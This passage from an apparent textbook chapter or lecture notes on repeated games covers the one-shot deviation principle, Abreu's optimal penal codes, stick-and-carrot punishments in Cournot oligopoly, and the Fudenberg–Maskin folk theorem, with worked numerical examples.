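Adding the two equations and dividing by 1 + δ gives T + S = R + P. When this condition holds, both equations have the same solution, δ = (T − R)/(R − S), which is always below 1 in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, no δ satisfies both. The handout's game meets the condition because both sums are 3, but the running game does not, because T + S is 3 and R + P is 4.

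In *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) derived equivalent conditions from a principle they call subgame parity. If two histories leave Bob with the same strategy for the future, then in a subgame-perfect equilibrium Ann must get the same payoff from then on after either history, because she is playing a best reply to the same strategy. Under tit-for-tat, Bob ignores his own last action, so if Ann cooperated in the last period, her payoff from then on must be the same whether Bob cooperated or defected.

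Changing the running game so that a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of −1 shows how fragile this is. The two sums are then equal, and tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/3. Defecting now gains Ann 1 today, whatever Bob does. It also lowers her payoff tomorrow by 3, whatever she does then, because Bob will defect instead of cooperating. At δ = 1/3 the gain and the discounted loss cancel, so every sequence of actions gives her the same payoff, and tit-for-tat is a best reply only because every strategy is.

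Kalai and colleagues extend the result to any "reactive" strategy, one that responds only to the opponent's past actions. If at least one player in the prisoner's dilemma uses such a strategy, and the pair of strategies remains subgame-perfect over some range of the other player's discount factor, however narrow, then both players must always defect. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that the other reactive equilibria are reasonable solutions to the game.

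Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift avoid this result because each player also responds to their own past actions. The handout's first version of grim trigger, in which players react only to each other's defections, is not subgame-perfect. Making both players respond to a defection by either one fixes this.

The failure of the on-path check also doesn't show up with the handout's payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is at least as good as alternating when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), and at least as good as permanent defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). These thresholds are equal when T + S = R + P, as in the handout, so a student who checked only the path there would get the right condition for a Nash equilibrium, δ ≥ 1/2. The on-path check is too lenient for tit-for-tat only when R + P exceeds T + S, as it does in the running game.

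### The correct test for a Nash equilibrium

For a Nash equilibrium, we have to compare following the plan with the best the deviator could do afterwards, given how the others will respond. Let W(h,a) be the highest continuation payoff Ann could get, with any strategy, after taking action a at history h. If the plan does not involve randomising, it is a Nash equilibrium if and only if, for each player, every on-path history h and every action a that the plan does not prescribe there,

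(1 − δ)u(a) + δW(h,a) ≤ V(h).

This covers every deviation that could affect Ann's payoff, because any such deviation must depart from the plan at some history on the path, and after her first departure she can't get more than W(h,a). The on-path one-shot check uses V(h,a), her payoff from returning to the plan, instead of W(h,a). V(h,a) is never higher than W(h,a) but can be lower, so the check may pass a plan that is not a Nash equilibrium.

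Against tit-for-tat, Ann's best reply after defecting depends on her patience. If δ is below 1/2, she should keep defecting, for an average payoff of 1. If δ is above 1/2, she should accept one period of punishment and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 4δ − 1. If she followed tit-for-tat herself, she would alternate between cooperating and defecting, which is never best in this game.

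The one-shot deviation principle can still help find W, because finding the best reply to a fixed strategy is a one-player problem. At δ = 0.3, for example, "always defect" passes the one-shot check in both of Ann's situations. If Bob is about to cooperate, she gets 3.1 by always defecting and 3.03 by departing from it once. If he is about to defect, she gets 1 by always defecting and 0.23 by departing once. Always defecting is therefore her best reply, and W after her first defection is 1.

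A fixed last period does not rescue the on-path check. Dall'Ara gives a Nash equilibrium of a game played twice without discounting and points out that one-shot arguments can't be used to verify it. These payoffs fit the example, with the row player's listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −1.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Down** | −2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The plan is for the row player to play Up and then Down, while the column player plays Right in both periods. If the first period goes differently, the column player switches to Left in the second, while the row player still plays Down. Following the plan gives the row player −1 + 0 = −1. If the row player plays Down in the first period instead, they get 0 in that period, then −2 in the second if they play Down as planned, or −1.5 if they switch to Up, their best reply to Left. Both totals are worse than −1, so the threat of Left deters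 the row player from deviating in the first period.

If −1.5 is changed to −0.5, the on-path check still compares −1 with −2 and passes. But the row player can now get a total of −0.5 by playing Down and then Up, so the plan is no longer a Nash equilibrium.

### When the path is enough

The two tests agree if the plan prescribes a best reply for the deviator after any first deviation, since V(h,a) then equals W(h,a). Grim trigger has this property, because defecting is the best reply to permanent defection. So does Colin's threat to punish Rowena forever, because while he punishes, she can do no better than return to the plan. Checking a single greedy period was therefore enough to show that their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

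The on-path check is also enough if every deviation leads back to a point on the path. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study such a case. Many anonymous players meet in pairs, and a player who cheats can leave and find a new partner who doesn't know about it. Grim punishment fails here because the cheater leaves before it starts. Instead, everyone follows the same fixed sequence of actions, and a player whose partner departs from it leaves, so both return to the start of the sequence with new partners.

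In one example, partners can get 4, 5 or 8 each per round by choosing matching actions. The best deviation pays 11 when the agreed action pays 5, and 14 when it pays 8. If the agreed sequence pays 4, then 5, then 8 forever, a very patient player who cheats in every second round averages (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5, and one who cheats in every third round averages (4 + 5 + 14)/3, or about 7.7. Both do worse than the 8 they could get by cooperating. If the partners skip the round that pays 5, a player can alternate between 4 and 14 for an average of 9, so the arrangement no longer deters cheating.

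We can see algebraically why a single deviation is enough to test. Let V be the discounted average payoff from the start of the sequence. Suppose a player follows it for k rounds and then cheats, and let E be the contribution of those k + 1 rounds to the player's discounted average. The player then starts again, so cheating once is unprofitable if

E + δᵏ⁺¹V ≤ V, which is the same as E/(1 − δᵏ⁺¹) ≤ V.

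The left side of the second inequality is the payoff from cheating in this way with every partner forever, so doing that is profitable exactly when cheating once is.

A player could also cheat at a different point with each partner. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, handle this case by induction. After the first deviation, the rest of the game is a scaled copy of the original, so if no smaller number of deviations is profitable, adding one more at the start doesn't help. This covers any finite number of deviations, but we also need the truncation step for players who never stop cheating.

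The check must include every way of deviating from the path, including leaving a partner without having cheated. Fleischmann and colleagues describe a game in which two players can coordinate each round on an outcome that gives one of them 1 and the other 0, but both lose 100 if their actions mismatch, so neither would ever choose a different action. If the first round gives one player, Ann, 1, she can follow the plan for that round, leave, and get 1 again with a new partner. If players may also be assigned a different role with each new partner, the game after a restart is no longer an exact copy for Ann. Repeated cheating might then benefit her even though cheating once does not, but only if cheating once benefits somebody in the other role, so checking both roles is still sufficient.

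In the running game, new partners can't start by cooperating, because a player who cheats and leaves every time would get 4 per period instead of 3. If they both defect in the first period and cooperate afterwards, the sequence is worth 1 + 2δ, so cheating on a cooperating partner is unprofitable when δ ≥ 1/2, by the same inequality as for win-stay, lose-shift. Under win-stay, lose-shift, mutual defection is a punishment that occurs only if someone deviates, but here every new pair has to go through it, because nobody can tell a newcomer from somebody who has just cheated. Berker and Conitzer call this period hazing, and they prove that finding a sequence with the least total hazing is NP-hard, even though a given sequence is easy to check.

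Two players who can't separate can use the same plan by restarting the sequence with each other after any deviation. Every history then leads to a point in the sequence that also occurs on the agreed path. Checking the agreed path therefore covers every history, and if the plan passes, it is subgame perfect.

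## Which outcomes can be enforced: individual rationality and the worst credible punishment

When a plan fails the one-shot check, another plan may still enforce the same outcome. At δ = 0.4, one period of punishment is too weak to keep Ann and Bob cooperating, but grim trigger sustains their cooperation. We can therefore ask whether any subgame-perfect equilibrium produces a given path, which is a sequence of action combinations, one for each period.

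In his 1988 article, Abreu showed that one punishment per player is enough to determine which outcomes can be enforced. The same punishment can follow any deviation by a given player, so there is no need to search through every punishment the players could threaten.

### One punishment path for each player

A simple strategy profile for n players consists of n + 1 paths, the agreed path and one punishment path for each player. Play starts on the agreed path. If a player departs alone from the current path, everyone switches to the first period of that player's punishment path. For example, Ann's punishment restarts if she departs from it, and Bob's begins if he departs from Ann's. The players ignore simultaneous departures by two or more players.

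Win-stay, lose-shift is a simple profile because any deviation by a single player starts or restarts its one-period punishment. The k-period punishment described earlier is not a simple profile, because its countdown continues whatever the players do.

After any history, play is at some point on one of the n + 1 paths, so we only have to check one-shot deviations at those points. Let u be a player's payoff in the current period if everyone follows the path, and d the most the player could get in that period by departing alone. Let V′ be the player's continuation payoff from the next period if nobody departs, and p the payoff from the start of the player's punishment path. A one-shot deviation is unprofitable if

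(1 − δ)(d − u) ≤ δ(V′ − p).

By the one-shot deviation principle, the profile is subgame-perfect if and only if this holds for every player at every point on every path.

In the first period of a player's own punishment, following the path is worth p, and departing is worth (1 − δ)d + δp because the punishment restarts. The condition for departing to be unprofitable therefore simplifies to p ≥ d, which means the whole punishment must be worth at least the best payoff the player could get in its first period. A player may accept a painful first period if the later periods are good enough to be worth reaching without delay.

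### Why simple profiles are enough

Let w be Ann's lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. In any such equilibrium, however complicated its punishments, the players' strategies after Ann deviates also form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, so they give her at least w. If the players instead respond to her deviation by following the path of an equilibrium that gives her exactly w, deviating is no more attractive than before, so she still has no reason to leave the agreed path.

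We can do the same for Bob. The two punishment paths are also subgame-perfect equilibrium paths, so the same replacement works for departures from them. After all the replacements, only three paths remain, and they form a simple profile with the original outcome. Abreu calls a collection of worst punishments an optimal penal code.

This argument needs an equilibrium that gives Ann exactly w. Suppose we had only a sequence of equilibria whose payoffs to her approach w. If the stage game has finitely many actions, infinitely many of these equilibria have the same first-period actions, infinitely many of those also agree in the second period, and so on, which gives us a limiting path. With discounting, this path gives her w, and the inequalities that deterred deviations still hold in the limit. In *Repeated Games* (2006), Ray proves that such an equilibrium exists more generally, for compact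 sets of actions and continuous payoffs. Both Ray and Abreu consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

In Sorin's plan for long-run averages, the length of a punishment depends on how much the deviator has gained. But when players discount future payoffs, Abreu writes, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime".

Simultaneous moves also matter, because one punishment per player may not be enough if the others can respond to a deviation within the same period. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015) show this in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*. In a version of their example, a firm can stay out of a market, enter on a small scale or enter on a large scale. The incumbent can respond only to small-scale entry, which it can accept or fight.

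| First period | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 11 |
| Small entry, accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Small entry, fought | 1 | 5 |
| Large entry | 3 | 3 |

In a second and last period, the firms can coordinate on an outcome that gives each of them 6, 4 or 2. If the entrant stays out and they then coordinate on 6, it gets 6 in total. If they coordinate on 2 after any entry, the incumbent prefers accepting small entry (6 + 2) to fighting it (5 + 2), so the entrant gets 8 by entering. The incumbent will fight if the firms coordinate on 4 after a fight and on 2 if it doesn't fight. But if large entry also leads to 4, the entrant gets 3 + 4 = 7 from it. To keep the entrant out, the firms must coordinate on 4 after a fight and on 2 after large entry. The one-shot deviation principle still holds, but the punishment has to depend on what the entrant did.

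### The test for an outcome

In a repeated game with simultaneous moves, we now have a test for any path. Let wᵢ be player i's worst equilibrium payoff. Some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the path if and only if, for every player i and every period t,

(1 − δ)(dᵢ(t) − uᵢ(t)) ≤ δ(Vᵢ(t + 1) − wᵢ).

The left side is the immediate gain from the best deviation, weighted by 1 − δ. The right side is the discounted loss from then receiving the worst equilibrium payoff instead of the path's continuation payoff.

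We can rearrange the inequality to

Vᵢ(t) ≥ (1 − δ)dᵢ(t) + δwᵢ.

Both dᵢ(t) and wᵢ are at least the player's minmax payoff, so Vᵢ(t) must be too. The path must therefore be individually rational in every period, which is a stronger requirement than a good average payoff measured from the start. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to cooperate for five periods, after which Bob will exploit Ann forever. With δ = 0.5, the path is worth 2.875 to Ann at the start but −1 from the sixth period, when she could get 1 by defecting.

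An individually rational outcome may still be unenforceable at a given δ. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation always gives each player a continuation payoff of 3, well above the minmax payoff of 1, but the computer search described earlier ruled it out at δ = 0.25. As δ approaches 1, the immediate gain from deviating matters less and the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for enforcement narrows, although the punishers also need a reason to punish.

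Permanent defection holds both players to their minmax payoff, so grim trigger uses the worst credible punishment, and no strategy can sustain cooperation when δ is below its threshold of 1/3. Ray gives a similar example in which several firms with equal, constant unit costs set prices, and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. If n firms share the market at a profitable price no higher than the monopoly price, one of them can undercut slightly and multiply its profit by almost n. Competition then drives profits to zero, which is also the minmax payoff. Sharing is worthwhile if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, so two firms need a δ of at least 1/2 and ten firms need at least 0.9. No other punishment can lower these thresholds.

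### When the stage-game equilibrium is not the worst threat

We can change this by giving Ann and Bob a third action, P, which hurts both of them. The table lists Ann's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| Ann's action | Bob plays C | Bob plays D | Bob plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C (cooperate)** | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| **D (defect)** | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| **P (punish)** | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Defecting is still Ann's best reply to everything Bob can do, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the stage game. The threat of reverting to it still supports cooperation when δ ≥ 1/3. But if Bob plays P, Ann can get at most −2, so her minmax payoff has fallen from 1 to −2.

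Consider a simple profile in which the agreed path is permanent cooperation and each player's punishment path is one period of mutual P followed by cooperation. The punishment is worth

p = −3(1 − δ) + 3δ = 6δ − 3.

There are two inequalities to check:

cooperate: 4(1 − δ) + δ(6δ − 3) ≤ 3, which simplifies to (6δ − 1)(1 − δ) ≥ 0;

punish: −2(1 − δ) + δ(6δ − 3) ≤ 6δ − 3, which simplifies to 6δ − 3 ≥ −2.

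Both hold exactly when δ ≥ 1/6. The thresholds coincide because either deviation gains 1 today, by yielding 4 instead of 3 or −2 instead of −3, and leads to −3 instead of 3 in the next period. The deviation is therefore unprofitable if 1 ≤ 6δ.

At δ = 1/6, the punishment is worth exactly −2, the minmax payoff. No punishment can do better. Even if a defector always received −2 from the next period onward, deterring defection would require

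4(1 − δ) − 2δ ≤ 3,

which again means δ ≥ 1/6.

Cooperation and the harsh punishment both disappear when δ is below 1/6. They depend on each other, since players cooperate to avoid the punishment and accept the punishment because it leads back to cooperation. Mutual C and mutual P each require both players to give up 1 today. The two players' payoffs never add up to more than 6, so at least one player can expect no more than 3 in the future and has at most 3 − (−2) = 5 to lose. This is too little when δ is below 1/6. Every other combination except mutual defection requires somebody to give up at least 2 for a future worth at most 4, which takes a δ of at least 1/4. Permanent defection is therefore the only equilibrium without randomisation, and the worst equilibrium payoff is 1. When δ reaches 1/6, the worst equilibrium payoff drops to −2.

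This mutual support may look circular, since we need to know the worst equilibrium payoff to find out what is an equilibrium. Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti resolved the difficulty with the idea of a self-generating set of payoffs. Each payoff in such a set must be the weighted average of a payoff today and a continuation payoff from the same set, and punishments from the set must deter every deviation today. Ray uses the one-shot deviation principle to prove that all payoffs in a self-generating set are equilibrium payoffs. At δ = 1/6, the payoffs 3 and −2, each received by both players, form such a set:

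3 = (5/6) × 3 + (1/6) × 3

−2 = (5/6) × (−3) + (1/6) × 3

The threat of −2 deters deviations in both cases. The set of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest self-generating set, which Burkov and Chaib-draa's computer search approximates from outside.

The worst equilibrium payoff need not equal the minmax payoff at every higher δ. At δ = 1/4, one period of mutual P followed by permanent defection gives −2, and at δ = 1/2, two periods of P do the same. At δ = 0.2, no equilibrium without randomisation gives Ann exactly −2. One period of mutual P would have to be followed by an average payoff of 2, which she could get only by cooperating once and then being punished again, and she would have so little to lose that she would defect instead. In another game, Ray also finds that more patience can leave the worst equilibrium payoff slightly above the minmax payoff, because a punishment lasts a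 whole number of periods. The gap becomes negligible as δ approaches 1.

Harsher punishments can also enforce outcomes other than cooperation. With P available, Ann and Bob can take turns exploiting each other at δ = 0.5. The victim's continuation payoff is 2/3, whereas defecting would bring 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Without P, δ would have to be at least 2/3. The players can also agree to follow the punishment path from the start, so two periods of mutual P followed by permanent defection is an equilibrium outcome at δ = 0.5, although both players would prefer almost any other outcome. The test identifies which outcomes the players could enforce, but gives no reason to expect that they will reach the best one.

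### Stick and carrot in oligopoly

Abreu developed these ideas to study how much a cartel can achieve without enforceable contracts. Economists had often assumed that firms would respond to cheating by returning to ordinary competition. Fudenberg and Maskin trace this approach to James Friedman, who showed that it can support any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the stage game. In Cournot's model of oligopoly, where firms choose quantities, they still profit under ordinary competition, so a harsher punishment may be credible.

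Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) describes the harshest symmetric punishments. All firms produce a large quantity for one period, the stick, and then return to a collusive quantity, the carrot. According to the passages reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), the harshest such scheme is harsher than reverting to the Cournot equilibrium and at least as harsh as any other symmetric punishment. Its carrot is the most collusive symmetric output that the scheme itself can sustain.

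For example, two firms each have a cost of 12 per unit, and the price is 24 minus their total output.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each | Best profit from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (joint monopoly) | 18 | 18 | 20.25 |
| 4 (Cournot equilibrium) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 (stick) | 14 | 10 | 12.25 |

If the firms threaten to return to the Cournot equilibrium forever, they can sustain the monopoly output when

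18 ≥ 20.25(1 − δ) + 16δ,

so δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Now suppose that they produce 5 each for one period after any deviation and then go back to 3. Deviating gains a firm 2.25 in either state and replaces a profit of 18 with 10 in the next period. Both inequalities therefore become 2.25 ≤ 8δ, and the threshold falls to 9/32, or about 0.28. The firms still make money during this price war, but less than they would under ordinary competition.

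At a lower δ, the firms can't sustain the monopoly output with a symmetric punishment, but they can still collude partially. Abreu's two equations set the gain from deviating in each state equal to δ times the difference between the carrot and stick profits. At δ = 0.2, the solution is a carrot output of about 3.29 and a stick output of about 4.71. Each firm then earns 17.8 per period, compared with 17.2 under the best scheme that punishes by returning to the Cournot equilibrium.

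Symmetric punishments are not always the worst available. At δ = 9/32, the stick-and-carrot punishment in the example is worth 12.25 to each firm, while each firm's minmax payoff is zero, because its competitor could produce enough to make any sales unprofitable. *A note on Abreu (1986)* explains that whenever a symmetric punishment leaves the firms more than their minmax payoff, some asymmetric punishment is harsher. Asymmetric punishments are complicated, however, and Abreu could not describe them as fully as symmetric ones. Delbono and Lambertini (2016), in *On Globally Optimal Punishments in the Repeated Cournot Game*, find that small cartels may need two periods of punishment to reach the global optimum. This is consistent with Abreu's work, since he claimed global optimality only for some parameter values.

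Returning to the stage-game equilibrium is a credible punishment, so the worst credible punishment always supports at least as much collusion. But a 2006 paper by Colombo and Labrecciosa reported that optimal punishments did worse when marginal costs were decreasing. Azacis and Collie (2007), in *The optimality of optimal punishments in Cournot supergames*, traced this result to a calculation that mistakenly allowed a firm deviating from the punishment to produce a negative quantity.

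### When firms cannot lose enough

How well a punishment deters depends on its total discounted payoff, so firms can sometimes choose between a short, severe price war and a longer, milder one. In a model from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, the best price war of each kind has a discounted payoff of exactly zero, so both support the same cartel output.

This equivalence fails if there is a limit on how much firms can lose in a single period. In *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability* (2012), Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel study such limits, which may come from production capacity, financial markets or regulation. They point out that Abreu's model has no limit on losses, because firms can always lose more by producing more at a price below cost. When a limit binds, firms can extend the punishment, but this only partly makes up for the lost severity.

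Suppose that in the example above, neither firm's profit can fall below 14 in any period. With one period of punishment, a deviator can lose at most 18 − 14 = 4, so sustaining the monopoly output requires 2.25 ≤ 4δ, or a δ of at least about 0.56. A punishment lasting several periods can lower this threshold, but it must be worth at least as much as the best deviation in its first period. The largest output the firms can use is about 4.41 each, against which a deviator can earn 14.39. The punishment can't be worth less than this, so the threshold is 2.25/(20.25 − 14.39), or about 0.38, compared with 0.28 without the profit floor.

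Billette de Villemeur and colleagues relate their results to a minimum retail price for gasoline in Quebec. Gagné and colleagues found in 2006 that after the government introduced the minimum, price wars became milder but lasted longer, so average margins hardly changed. One would expect this if retailers were substituting longer punishments for harsher ones.

### Looking for punishments in pricing algorithms

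The outcome test implies that if a path requires a player to give up an immediate gain, the others must act differently after a deviation, because the right side of the inequality must be positive. An outsider could look for this change in behaviour. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, apply this to pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. They measure how much an algorithm's choices change when its competitor has just defected, and subtract a penalty proportional to that change from the algorithm's reward during training. This substantially reduced collusion in simulated markets where firms set prices or quantities.

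Their guarantee holds only under their assumption that colluding algorithms have learned a simple profile that is subgame-perfect. They base this assumption on earlier experiments in which algorithms retaliated against price cuts and then returned to high prices. Retaliation alone does not show that the profile is subgame-perfect, because an algorithm might punish even when punishing is unprofitable, or respond poorly in situations it rarely met in training. Their printed inequality leaves out the discount factor on the punishment payoff, which makes it stricter than the exact test when that payoff is positive.

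### Different punishments for different players

In the game with action P, the same punishment path worked for both players. Ray presents an example from Abreu in which a separate path for each player works better. Two firms choose low, medium or high output, and the table lists the row firm's profit first.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
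| **High** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

In the stage-game equilibrium, both firms choose medium output, and each firm's minmax payoff is zero. The firms want to sustain low output. The first four punishments below come from Ray, and the last is a variation on the third.

| Punishment of a firm that deviates | Smallest δ that passes |
|---|---|
| Both choose medium forever | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| Both choose high once, then low forever | 3/5 = 0.60 |
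| Deviator medium and other firm high once, then deviator low and other firm medium forever | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| Deviator low and other firm high forever | 8/15 ≈ 0.53 |
| Deviator medium and other firm high once, then both low forever | 5/14 ≈ 0.36 |

The fourth punishment holds the deviator to the minmax payoff of zero at any δ from 8/15 upward. If it were credible at every δ, the firms could sustain low output whenever 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. It is not, because the punishing firm earns 7 from high output but could earn 15 by switching to medium. The last punishment is milder at high values of δ, but the punisher has less to gain by refusing to carry it out. A firm that chooses high output against medium gives up only 2 in that period and then returns to a profit of 10. At δ = 5/14, this punishment gives the deviator a payoff of 1, which is just low enough to sustain low output.

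## Giving the punishers a reason to punish

In the last example, a firm could not credibly hold its competitor to zero forever, because it would earn more by stopping. Holding a player to the minmax payoff can reduce the punisher's payoff more than the target's. A plan passes the one-shot check only if the punishers also prefer to follow it.

This matters for the folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games. Under this theorem, sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give everybody more than their minmax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes yields them on average. In the proof for Nash equilibrium, if a player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. But this threat may be empty, like Colin's. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete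 Information*, worked out when the theorem also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Punishments that hurt the punisher more

These payoffs fit an example of theirs. Each player can help or hurt the other.

| | Bob helps | Bob hurts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Ann hurts** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Helping is always a player's best reply. If Bob hurts Ann, she can get at most 0, her minmax payoff, but Bob gets −2 while he holds her to that payoff.

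The theorem covers payoffs of 0.5 each. Suppose the players watch a public random device, which selects "both help" with probability 3/4 and "both hurt" with probability 1/4. When it selects "both hurt", Ann can gain 1 by helping.

Bob could respond by hurting Ann just long enough to cancel her gain. If he refused, Ann could punish him for longer, and so on. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein used such hierarchies for players who do not discount. With δ = 0.99, Bob must punish Ann for 3 periods. He will do so only if refusing would bring him 18 periods of punishment, and Ann will carry out those 18 only if refusing would bring her 187. But Bob would never punish Ann for 187 periods at a payoff of −2 per period, because even being held to zero forever would be better for him. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the hierarchy breaks down in this game at every δ below 1, since a longer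 punishment can add only a limited amount to the discounted loss.

With two players, a simpler solution is for both to punish each other at the same time. After any deviation, they hurt each other for one period and then return to the agreement. A deviation from the punishment restarts it. A player who helps when both should hurt gains 1 today but gets −1 instead of 0.5 tomorrow, which is unprofitable if 1 ≤ 1.5δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. The same condition makes deviating from the agreed path unprofitable. Bob has less reason to refuse to punish, because Ann is hurting him too and he would get 0 by helping instead of 1.

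Fudenberg and Maskin prove that mutual punishment works in every two-player game if the players are patient enough. Each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods, enough to outweigh the gain from deviating. The players must also be patient enough that the punishment periods and the return to cooperation are together worth more than the minmax payoff.

### Three phases and a bonus

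With three players, Ann may need one action to keep Bob's payoff low and a different one to keep Carol's low, so the players cannot always punish each other simultaneously. Fudenberg and Maskin instead use strategies that reward the punishers afterwards.

To keep the formulas short, we measure each player's payoffs so that the minmax payoff is zero. Let v be a player's payoff from the agreement, and let r be a lower payoff that is still above zero. The plan has three phases.

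- In phase A, everybody follows the agreement and gets v.
- If a player deviates alone, phase B begins. The others hold the deviator to zero for N periods, during which a punisher gets w per period, possibly a large negative number.
- Phase C then lasts forever. The deviator gets r, and each of the others gets r plus a bonus b.

If one player alone deviates from phase B or C, phase B restarts with that player as the target. The quantities v, r and w can differ between players, and a player's w can also depend on whom that player is punishing.

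Let M be the most a player can get in any single period. A player who deviates once, other than during their own punishment, gets at most M today, zero for N periods, and r from then on. That is worth

(1 − δ)M + δᴺ⁺¹r.

Call this amount D. By the one-shot deviation principle, the following comparisons are enough.

| Player's situation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Phase A | D ≤ v |
| Phase B, as the target, with n periods left | δᴺ⁺¹r ≤ δⁿr |
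| Phase B, as a punisher, with n periods left | D ≤ (1 − δⁿ)w + δⁿ(r + b) |
| Phase C, as the former target | D ≤ r |
| Phase C, as a former punisher | D ≤ r + b |

The target's condition always holds, because resisting brings at most zero today and delays the return to r. The former target's condition implies those for phase A and for former punishers. Dividing it by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

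M ≤ r(1 + δ + … + δᴺ).

For very patient players, the sum is close to N + 1, so we choose N large enough that (N + 1)r exceeds M for every player.

In the remaining condition, the punisher's, the punishment periods have less weight as δ approaches 1 with N fixed, so the right side approaches r + b while D approaches r. Any positive bonus therefore satisfies the condition if players are patient enough, however much the punisher loses during the punishment.

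Suppose M = 4, r = 1 and w = −5. Then N = 4 is long enough. Without a bonus, the punisher's condition at the start of phase B fails at every δ below 1. With a bonus of 0.5, the condition holds when δ is at least about 0.98. With a bonus of 0.1, δ must be at least about 0.996.

The bonus for punishing must not go to the deviator. A punisher who refuses to punish becomes the next target, and the bonus gives her a reason to punish only if she loses it by refusing. The game must therefore allow the players to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure this by assuming that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

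They use a game in which three players always get the same payoff to show what can go wrong otherwise. Each player chooses heads or tails, and everybody gets 1 if all three match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to zero by choosing different faces, so the minmax payoff is zero. Yet for any δ below 1, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4.

To see why, consider any probabilities with which the three might choose heads. At least two players each choose the same face with probability 1/2 or more, so the third can match them with probability at least 1/4 by choosing that face too. Let w* be the lowest equilibrium payoff. In any equilibrium, some player can get at least 1/4 today and at least w* afterwards, so the equilibrium's payoff must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw*. Because this holds for equilibria with payoffs as close to w* as we like, w* must also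 be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw*, and therefore at least 1/4. Without discounting, equilibrium payoffs can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The phases also need a way to produce payoffs that no single combination of actions gives. Players can use a public random device or a fixed sequence of actions, but the sequence must not leave one player with a long run of bad periods, because that player would then abandon it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, prove that if players are sufficiently patient, there is always a sequence that gives exactly the required payoffs and whose continuation payoffs stay as close to them as one likes. The checks above then need only a small safety margin.

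A future bonus cannot motivate a player who will not be there to collect it. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which one or more long-run players face opponents who play only once. In this example, the long-run player chooses the row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| **Down** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

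Right would hold the lasting player to −2, but it is never a one-time opponent's best reply. The harshest action an opponent might choose is Left, which holds the lasting player to 0. But the opponent prefers Left to Middle only if the lasting player chooses Down with probability at least 1/2. The lasting player therefore has to take part in their own punishment, at an average payoff of −1/2 or less, and will do so only if they expect better payoffs later.

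### Punishers who randomise

Some punishments, like the coin toss in matching pennies, work only if the punisher is unpredictable. The other players see which action the punisher takes, but usually not whether the punisher chose it at random.

Suppose that Bob has to randomise between two actions, a and b, to hold Ann to her minmax payoff, and that a pays him 1 more today. If the same future followed both, he would always choose a, and nobody could prove that he had not randomised. The one-shot check therefore requires him to be exactly indifferent:

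(1 − δ)u(a) + δV(h,a) = (1 − δ)u(b) + δV(h,b).

No other action may give him more than this. Since u(a) is 1 higher than u(b), his continuation payoff after b must be higher by

V(h,b) − V(h,a) = (1 − δ)/δ.

This is about 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and 0.05 at δ = 0.95.

Fudenberg and Maskin arrange this by adjusting the bonus. In their 1991 version, if Bob's discounted average payoff during phase B turns out to be R, his payoff in phase C falls by R(1 − δᴺ)/δᴺ compared with r + b. His payoff from the start of phase B is then

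(1 − δᴺ)R + δᴺ(r + b) − (1 − δᴺ)R = δᴺ(r + b),

whichever of the prescribed actions he happened to take. If Bob gets an extra 1 in the first period of a four-period punishment, for example, his payoff in phase C falls by about 0.15 at δ = 0.9. For a fixed N, the adjustment shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, so the bonus can absorb it. If Bob takes an action outside the prescribed mixture, the others can see that he has deviated and punish him as before.

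The compensation has to be exact. If it were slightly too generous after b, Bob would always choose b, and Ann could take advantage of that. In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin said that the folk theorem would hold approximately without a public random device. They later called this misleading, because approximate payoffs are not enough to keep punishers indifferent. Their 1991 result on sequences produces the required payoffs exactly.

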